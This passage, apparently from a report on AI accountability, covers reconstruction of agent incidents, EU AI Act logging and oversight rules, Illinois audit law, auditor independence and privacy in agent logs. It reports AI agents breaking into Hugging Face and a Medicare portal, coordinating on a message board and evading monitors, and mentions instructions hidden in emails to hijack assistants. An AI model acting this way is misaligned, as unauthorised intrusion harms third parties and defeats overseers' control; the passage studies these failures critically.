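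Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor can use the same method whenever two records should describe the same events.

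Better confirmation came from Hugging Face. The credentials that OpenAI found on July 20 included two that Hugging Face had already replaced after its own investigation, and Hugging Face's records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. The two companies had recorded the intrusion separately, so a false entry in one company's records would probably have conflicted with the other's. The bank could similarly compare its agent's transcript with the payment service's records, which the agent cannot edit.

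Outside records can confirm an agent's actions but not its reasons. Hugging Face's records, for example, can show that an agent used a certain credential, but only the agent's chain of thought gives any indication of why, and nobody else has an independent record of that.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the affected organisation doesn't seem to have noticed anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

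The harm was small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also called the impact "relatively minor".

About three months passed between the break-in and the prime minister's office learning of it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of past agent runs that began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government. On September 10, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

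Different failures caused these delays. Until August, OpenAI seems to have had no monitor that recognised the intrusion, although its records were good enough to reveal it later. By August 12, OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system. It only had to decide whom to tell and make sure they had received the message, so the agent's opacity did not contribute to the delay after that date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", but the government also added to the delay. His office learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

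OpenAI was able to reconstruct the break-in from its logs, but far too late for anyone to step in. If the agent had taken patients' records, Australians would have gone almost three months without a warning.

On September 29, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company had apologised and planned to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney in October. That fits part of Bovens's definition of accountability, since an identifiable person was to face a forum that could question them. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027. As of early December, no Australian penalty or lawsuit appears to have followed.

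### Who answered for Hugging Face

OpenAI answered publicly as a company, announcing its role on July 21 and publishing its report five weeks later. Neither that report nor METR's identifies whoever advised against stopping the run on June 27. Naming that person might not have helped much, because it may have been unclear who could decide to pause or end a run. OpenAI's plan includes clarifying this. Blaming an on-call responder for a decision that no rule covered would risk creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

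Hugging Face, the main victim, chose not to sue. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources, and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that was not a victim, filed the first lawsuit. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against knowingly accessing computers without permission, and asks for an order to prevent further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

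A law on knowing access is hard to apply to this case because no OpenAI employee appears to have known about the intrusion while it was happening. Tyler Whitmer, the nonprofit's founder, argues that the law should still apply even though an AI system did the accessing. A court might have to decide whether an agent's knowledge can count as the company's, or whether it is enough that staff knew what the agents had already been doing in June.

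State governments have gone further. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless the company accepts outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). On November 16, California became the first state to sue over the attacks themselves.

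California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's own description of agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". These statements can both be true. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but by July 7 OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken control of an internal service and used it to get around the network. That knowledge was specific enough to suggest precautions. OpenAI took some, and the court may have to decide whether patching the known flaws was reasonable or whether the tests should have stayed off.

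The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of these incidents each counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the same as the API credits METR used. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct.

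A court order could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. That account could cover what METR's inquiry left out, such as who knew about the message board in June and what they told their managers. A settlement before trial could keep much of that private.

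California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

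The case could discourage companies from monitoring their systems. The alert of June 27 is strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger, and a company without that monitoring tool would have left no such evidence. If courts penalise companies only for dangers they knew about, a company can reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. The Hawley–Murphy bill avoids this problem by also covering developers that had reason to know.

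### What the number of incidents leaves out

Incident reports describe monitoring that failed or came too late. When a monitor catches an agent early and someone stops it, there is usually nothing to report, so published reports can't show how often monitoring fails. Suppose OpenAI lost control of agents exactly 80 times. Monitoring would have failed in about 1% of cases if its staff had stopped another 8,000 attempts in time, but in 80% if they had stopped only 20.

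The failures that become public are not a representative sample either. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, says OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. None of these counts include incidents that nobody has noticed.

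Individual decisions are also hard to judge from a single case. The alert of June 27 looks ominous because of what followed. To judge the on-call staff fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts they had received from earlier hacking tests and how many were harmless. If they had received hundreds of harmless ones, letting the run continue was an understandable mistake, and the fault lay more with a system that raised so many. If this was the first such alert, their decision is much harder to defend.

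The reports also cannot show that stopping the run in June would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI might have restarted the tests a week later with the same models. Acting in May might have done more, because the internal model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI believes the training reinforced this kind of collaboration.

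Measuring how well monitoring works would require OpenAI to publish its alerts as well as its incidents, including false alarms and runs that staff stopped in time. In September, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The framework may eventually supply some of the missing data, but only for events that OpenAI knows about and chooses to classify as incidents.

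## Laws and audits: what must be recorded and who may inspect it

OpenAI decides which events to disclose under its framework. Legislators can limit that choice by requiring companies to keep records, report certain events and admit inspectors. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on records, and Illinois has become the first US state to require outside audits of the largest developers.

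### What the EU requires, and of whom

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mostly systems for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets a loan, along with safety components of products such as lifts. If the bank lends in the EU, the model that refused Aisha Rahman is high-risk. The payments agent that released the £48,000 probably isn't, because the list covers judging people's creditworthiness but not paying suppliers, so the duties below probably wouldn't have applied to it.

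Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. A bank that builds a loan system around another company's model may be both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Function it mainly serves | What it presumes people can understand |
|---|---|---|
| The provider builds the system so that it can log events (Article 12) | Observing the act | Which events will matter later |
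| Provider and deployer keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Observing the act and, if the log names people, identifying who acted | Nothing, until somebody has to read them |
| The provider designs the system for human oversight, and the deployer assigns people to it (Articles 14 and 26) | Observing the act in time to stop it | The system's abilities, limits and output |
| The provider reports serious incidents (Article 73) | Imposing consequences, since an authority learns of the harm | Whether the system probably caused the harm |

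Deterrence comes from fines, which for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 gives people in Rahman's position a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell her that the model rated her income too low for her debts. It could say this in good faith without knowing that her name had also mattered, because Article 86 doesn't require it to rerun her application with a different name first.

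Most of these duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to August 2, 2028 for products. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, systems already on the market before those dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed a loan model in November 2027 and hardly changed it might never have to comply. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest.

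The Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk but not incident reporting, which starts on August 2, 2026, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. It is therefore unclear which systems anyone has to report on before December 2027.

### Logs with few required fields

*Article 12*, from the European Commission's official guide to the Act, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, track the system's performance after release and let the deployer monitor it. Providers must work out for themselves which events those are.

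Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for loan models, and its wording does not require their logs to name the employee who approved a refusal.

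A provider might therefore record only inputs, outputs, times and model versions and consider that enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that such logs don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share high-risk work. It points out that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, none of which appear in a list of system events. This is convincing as advice but less certain as a reading of the law, because Article 12 is vague enough to allow the provider's interpretation.

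Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, but banks keep their logs under the rules for financial records. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in within 54 days, so six months would have been enough to find it. Six months could be too short for Rahman if she learned a year later that the bank had refused other applicants with similar names.

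A provider must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. That is twenty times the minimum for logs. The list of what to keep doesn't mention the model itself. Three years after Rahman was refused a loan, an investigator might have a full description of the loan model, but no record of her application and no copy of the model to rerun it on.

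### Overseers who are supposed to understand

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to assuming that AI systems are transparent. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, or halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. They should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

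This is possible even with an opaque model, because the wording does not require anyone to read the model's weights. People can learn a model's limitations from test results. The bank's loan officer, for example, could learn from them that approval rates vary with the applicant's name.

Interpreting a single output correctly is harder. If a model gives Rahman a 12% chance of default, the officer can check how often borrowers with that score have defaulted. But when a language model refuses her and writes that her income is too low, the officer can understand the sentence and still be wrong about why she was refused. Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", and in 2026 those tools often can't establish the reason for a refusal.

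A person's power to override a system depends more on having time than on understanding it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. A deployer could meet these requirements and still give a reviewer only 56 seconds per alert. Ben Green found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies demand of them, and his finding applies here.

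Article 14 requires two people to separately verify each match when a system identifies people at a distance, with exceptions for police and border control. Two reviewers can still miss most errors if each catches few. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, together they would miss about 75% (0.864²).

### When the clock starts

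Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists accountability and early detection of risks among the aims of these reporting rules.

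A provider can meet the causal test without understanding its model. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending could qualify. Reruns of applications like Rahman's would be good evidence of such discrimination.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after documenting it. A 15-day limit would have roughly halved that delay, if such a law had applied to a research agent in Australia. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI documented the break-in, because the period begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident. The limit therefore never takes effect for a company that doesn't look for incidents, a weakness it shares with laws that punish companies only for dangers they knew about.

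Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later investigation into the causes of an incident. Developers who find a fault naturally want to patch or retrain the model, and doing so can destroy evidence. The rule might delay an urgent repair, but only briefly, since the provider just has to notify the authorities first.

### Inspectors and courts

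The Omnibus makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a large developer's own chatbot. According to the text on EUR-Lex, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and record the answers. They may also order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and preserve data, and may bring in outside experts and auditors.

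A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal. For a company with an annual turnover of €500 million, that is about €68,000 a day. Financial supervisors mostly oversee the bank's loan model instead. For lending systems, the provider certifies its own compliance, and the Act does not require an annual visit from an independent auditor.

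A fine goes to the EU budget and does not compensate the victim. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions the court could also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output, so the victim would not have had to trace the fault through the weights. These presumptions were close to the remedy that the economics of deterrence supports for missing records. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

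A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help neither Rahman nor the business that lost £48,000. California's AB 316 is narrower. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

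### The first American audit law

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each year, the auditor must examine whether the developer complied with the Act and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The final bill also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

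How useful these audits are will depend a good deal on what each developer promises. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before the bill's final passage, defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. If OpenAI's framework included its new rule of pausing within 30 minutes of a serious alert, an auditor could check the rule against the alert log. A promise to review alerts "as appropriate" would be almost impossible to break. Having to publish their frameworks puts some pressure on developers to promise more, but they also have a reason to promise less if they expect to be audited.

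The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. By Becker's formula, a first violation that saves the developer more than $1 million would be worth committing even if detection were certain.

Employees may be as useful as auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Act creates confidential reporting channels and protects staff who raise safety concerns. An employee who saw an alert go unanswered could report it without waiting for the annual audit.

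Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits of developers' compliance programmes. Both laws do require developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

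Two California bills from 2025 addressed AI auditing, but neither became law that year. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and an early version offered certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct.

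### How much an auditor gets to see

An auditor who sees only what a customer sees can miss most of the important evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. An auditor with only query access can send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to run Rahman's application 2,000 times. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also read activations, calculate how small changes inside the model would affect an answer, or retrain a copy to see what behaviour emerges. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

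Documents can be more useful than a model's weights for judging people's conduct. Suppose the bank's head of lending received a test report in March that showed the 8-point gap between names, and put the model into use in April. The report would reveal that the head of lending had been told about the gap, and an interview with its author might too, but no query or probe of the model would. Documents do not help, however, with a fault that nobody at the company has noticed.

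Companies worry that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors under a legal duty of confidentiality can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without handing over the weights. These precautions seem adequate for the documents, but the premises would have to be very secure to protect the weights of a leading model, which a state might want to steal.

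Some developers already give outsiders more than query access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a May 2026 report. The report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR asked for much more after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

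The request for training data is meant to help explain how a model came to behave as it did, which transcripts leave open. METR also suggests removing parts of the data and training again to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would be about the best possible evidence of a cause, but repeating even part of a large model's training is expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its inquiry with Redwood at OpenAI lasted six days. The AI Office can compel a company to let it question staff, while METR still needs the company to invite it.

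In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI on June 27 might have asked that day why the hacking test was still running.

US regulators have long stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks. David Beim, who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators stationed at an AI company would also be tempted to defer to it, and unlike bank examiners they would have no legal right to stay if the company wanted them out.

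The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that chose a friendly auditor and let the auditor only query its models might still claim to have complied.

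### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, testing a different arrangement on about half of them, chosen at random.

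- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, meaning dust and soot. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the auditors' characters. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

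The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the money or the repeat measurements mattered most. All three are relevant to Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor. A ban on financial interests would stop the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor would still hope to be hired again the next year. The state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Cooley reports that large developers must already pay assessments toward the cost of administering the Act, so the state has a way to raise the money.

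Repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. A regulator could instead test the auditors by giving them models with known hidden behaviours, like the 56 models Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*, and counting how many of the behaviours they find. Random assignment also works best with a large pool of auditors, but very few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and they often rely on the developers for access or computing power, as METR did at OpenAI.

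### What financial auditors can take for granted

Companies are legally required to keep the books that financial auditors inspect. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires adequate accounting records, gives auditors access to them at all times and lets auditors demand explanations from employees. Knowingly misleading an auditor is a crime. Since 1977, US law has required listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The nearest equivalent for AI is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply only to high-risk systems and lets the provider decide most of what to record. The frontier laws in Illinois, New York and California centre on frameworks and incident reports, so a developer may not have kept the transcripts an auditor needs to settle a question.

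Accounting also has settled rules for how to record a lease or an unpaid debt, and auditing standards for how to check the entry. An auditor can write to a bank to confirm how much money a company holds there. An AI auditor can similarly check an agent's actions against outside records, but not its reasons. There is also no agreed rule on how many reruns an audit needs. One auditor might run Rahman's application 1,000 times under each name and another only 30 times, which is too few to detect the gap, without either breaking a professional standard.

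Financial audit, however, has not solved the problem of independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, having a committee of the board hire them, and creating a regulator to inspect their work, but the company still pays its auditor. In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the regulator found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That share probably overstates the problem, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk. Still, financial auditors have had more than a century of practice, while AI auditors are only starting. The Illinois officials who receive AI auditors' reports will need staff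 who can tell a thorough audit from a poor one.

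## Privacy: what may be watched in people and in the AI systems they use

An AI agent has no legal right to privacy, so in some ways it is easier to monitor than a person. But much of what it reads and writes is somebody's private business, and an auditor who reads its transcripts also reads about the people who used it. Those people have legal rights that limit how closely others may watch them, even at work.

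### What an employer may read

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private company in Romania, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions (Chatzinikolaou, 2017). The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied any personal use, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

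In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated his right to respect for his private life and correspondence (SCL's *Employee Monitoring*, 2017). The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, not companies, so the question was whether Romania's courts had protected him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a question-and-answer sheet, they had failed to determine whether his employer had warned him that it might monitor his messages. Woods (2017) lists what national courts must consider in such cases:

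- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance;
- how far the monitoring went, and whether the employer read the messages or only recorded their flow, meaning who wrote to whom and when;
- what justified the monitoring;
- whether a less intrusive method was available;
- what consequences the employee faced;
- whether there were adequate safeguards.

The test allows a lot of monitoring. The bank can tell its clerk that it records every payment he approves, and then check the records. It would struggle to justify reading all his private messages in case one of them came from a fraudster. Workers elsewhere often have less protection. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of email monitoring, but the notice law doesn't require the monitoring to be proportionate.

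Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly in its guidelines. A system to detect burnout or depression remains illegal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud. The bank therefore may not use a webcam to estimate the clerk's nervousness when he approves a payment. It may use one to detect that a driver is tired, because the guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

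The ban also depends on the kind of data. It covers emotions inferred from keystrokes (HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*) but not from written text (CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*). So the bank may not infer the clerk's mood from his typing rhythm, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't stop it from using a model to search his emails for resentment. The email search would still have to satisfy data protection law and the Bărbulescu test.

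### Reading the machine instead

No current law gives an AI system a right to privacy. A bank can read its AI payments agent's chain of thought at every step, and record its activations if it has access to them, without warning the agent or looking for a less intrusive method. This may be a reason to ask for more transparency from machines than from people, whatever one thinks of the debate about double standards. Perhaps we ask for less from people because they have a right to privacy, and not because we overestimate how well we understand them.

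Some philosophers think that AI systems might one day have a claim against such inspection. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that safety work involves watching, deceiving and altering AI systems, which would need a justification if those systems had morally significant interests. On this view, researchers might need to justify running a blackmail test hundreds of times with altered activations. Sceptics answer that nobody has shown that today's systems experience anything. A model's complaint about being watched would be weak evidence of experience, since the model has learned from the writing of people who dislike being watched. Even if a system did have interests, reading its activations would probably wrong it less than altering them, and the people it might harm have interests too. Human privacy can also be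 overridden for a good enough reason, as the Bărbulescu test allows. And inspection is one of the few ways to find out whether a system has interests, so banning it for the system's sake could prevent anyone from ever finding out.

### What an email assistant's log contains

For now, the stronger reason to limit monitoring is that an agent's records contain a lot of information about other people. Suppose Elena, who works at the bank, has an AI assistant that handles her work email. One evening she writes: "Move Thursday's meeting with Tom. I've got a hospital scan, but don't tell him that. And find the message from the recruiter." The assistant searches her mailbox, opens 14 messages, moves the meeting and drafts a reply to the recruiter. A full log of those few minutes might contain the following.

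| Part of the log | What it reveals about Elena | What it reveals about her correspondents |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | She is having a scan and hiding it from Tom | The recruiter has approached a member of the bank's staff |
| Search results for "Thursday" | She belongs to a trade union, which has sent her a notice of a meeting | The names of the other members on the notice |
| Text of the messages opened | The salary she has asked for in a new job | A colleague's divorce, which he mentions to explain why he can't cover for her; a customer's account number |
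| Calendar | A weekly appointment marked "counselling" | Who else meets whom, and when |
| Chain of thought | A guess that she is about to resign | A guess that Tom would react badly |
| A draft she deleted | What she nearly told the recruiter about her manager | An accusation against the manager that she decided not to make |
| Times | She was dealing with email at 23:40 | When each of them usually replies |

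Elena knows she is using an assistant, but her colleague, who wrote only to her, may not know that a program has read about his divorce or that a company has kept a copy. The chain of thought also contains guesses that appear nowhere in the mailbox. These may be wrong, since Elena may only want to know what she is worth. A human secretary would learn just as much about her, but wouldn't normally write it all down in a searchable file.

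The bank can't solve this by leaving the messages out of the log, because the monitor can't protect Elena's correspondents from a hijacked assistant without reading what they wrote. A fraudster can hide instructions to the assistant in any email it opens, and a monitor that sees only "forwarded one file to an outside address" has little chance of telling an attack from an ordinary task.

An employer who opens this log is reading Elena's correspondence, so the Bărbulescu test presumably applies, although that case concerned an ordinary messaging account. Her privacy is better protected if software does most of the reading and people see only what it flags. But if Elena's assistant carries out 100 tasks a week and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%, a stranger will read about one of her harmless tasks each week. Users may object when they learn of this. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI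 Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

Users can also lose privacy later, when someone needs their old conversations as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them.

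In January 2025 the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. On May 13 the judge ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025).

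OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called this an overreach and said the order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, and businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Ordinary subscribers had no such exemption, so someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation could not get rid of it.

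OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

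By then the parties were fighting over who could read the logs. OpenAI offered to search a sample for conversations that might contain Times articles and hand over only those, but the newspaper refused, according to OpenAI's *Fighting NYT user privacy invasion*. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample with identifying details removed. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

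Stein thought the users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose telephones the government taps, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. This reasoning is fair for somebody who types a question into ChatGPT, but it fits Elena's colleague badly, since he told Elena about his divorce and told nothing to the company that runs her assistant.

### Rules that favour keeping less

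Auditors want long, detailed logs, but European data protection law generally favours short ones. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It may keep the data in identifiable form for only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so each company has to choose one and be able to defend it. Stricter conditions apply to data about health and union membership, and Elena's log contains both.

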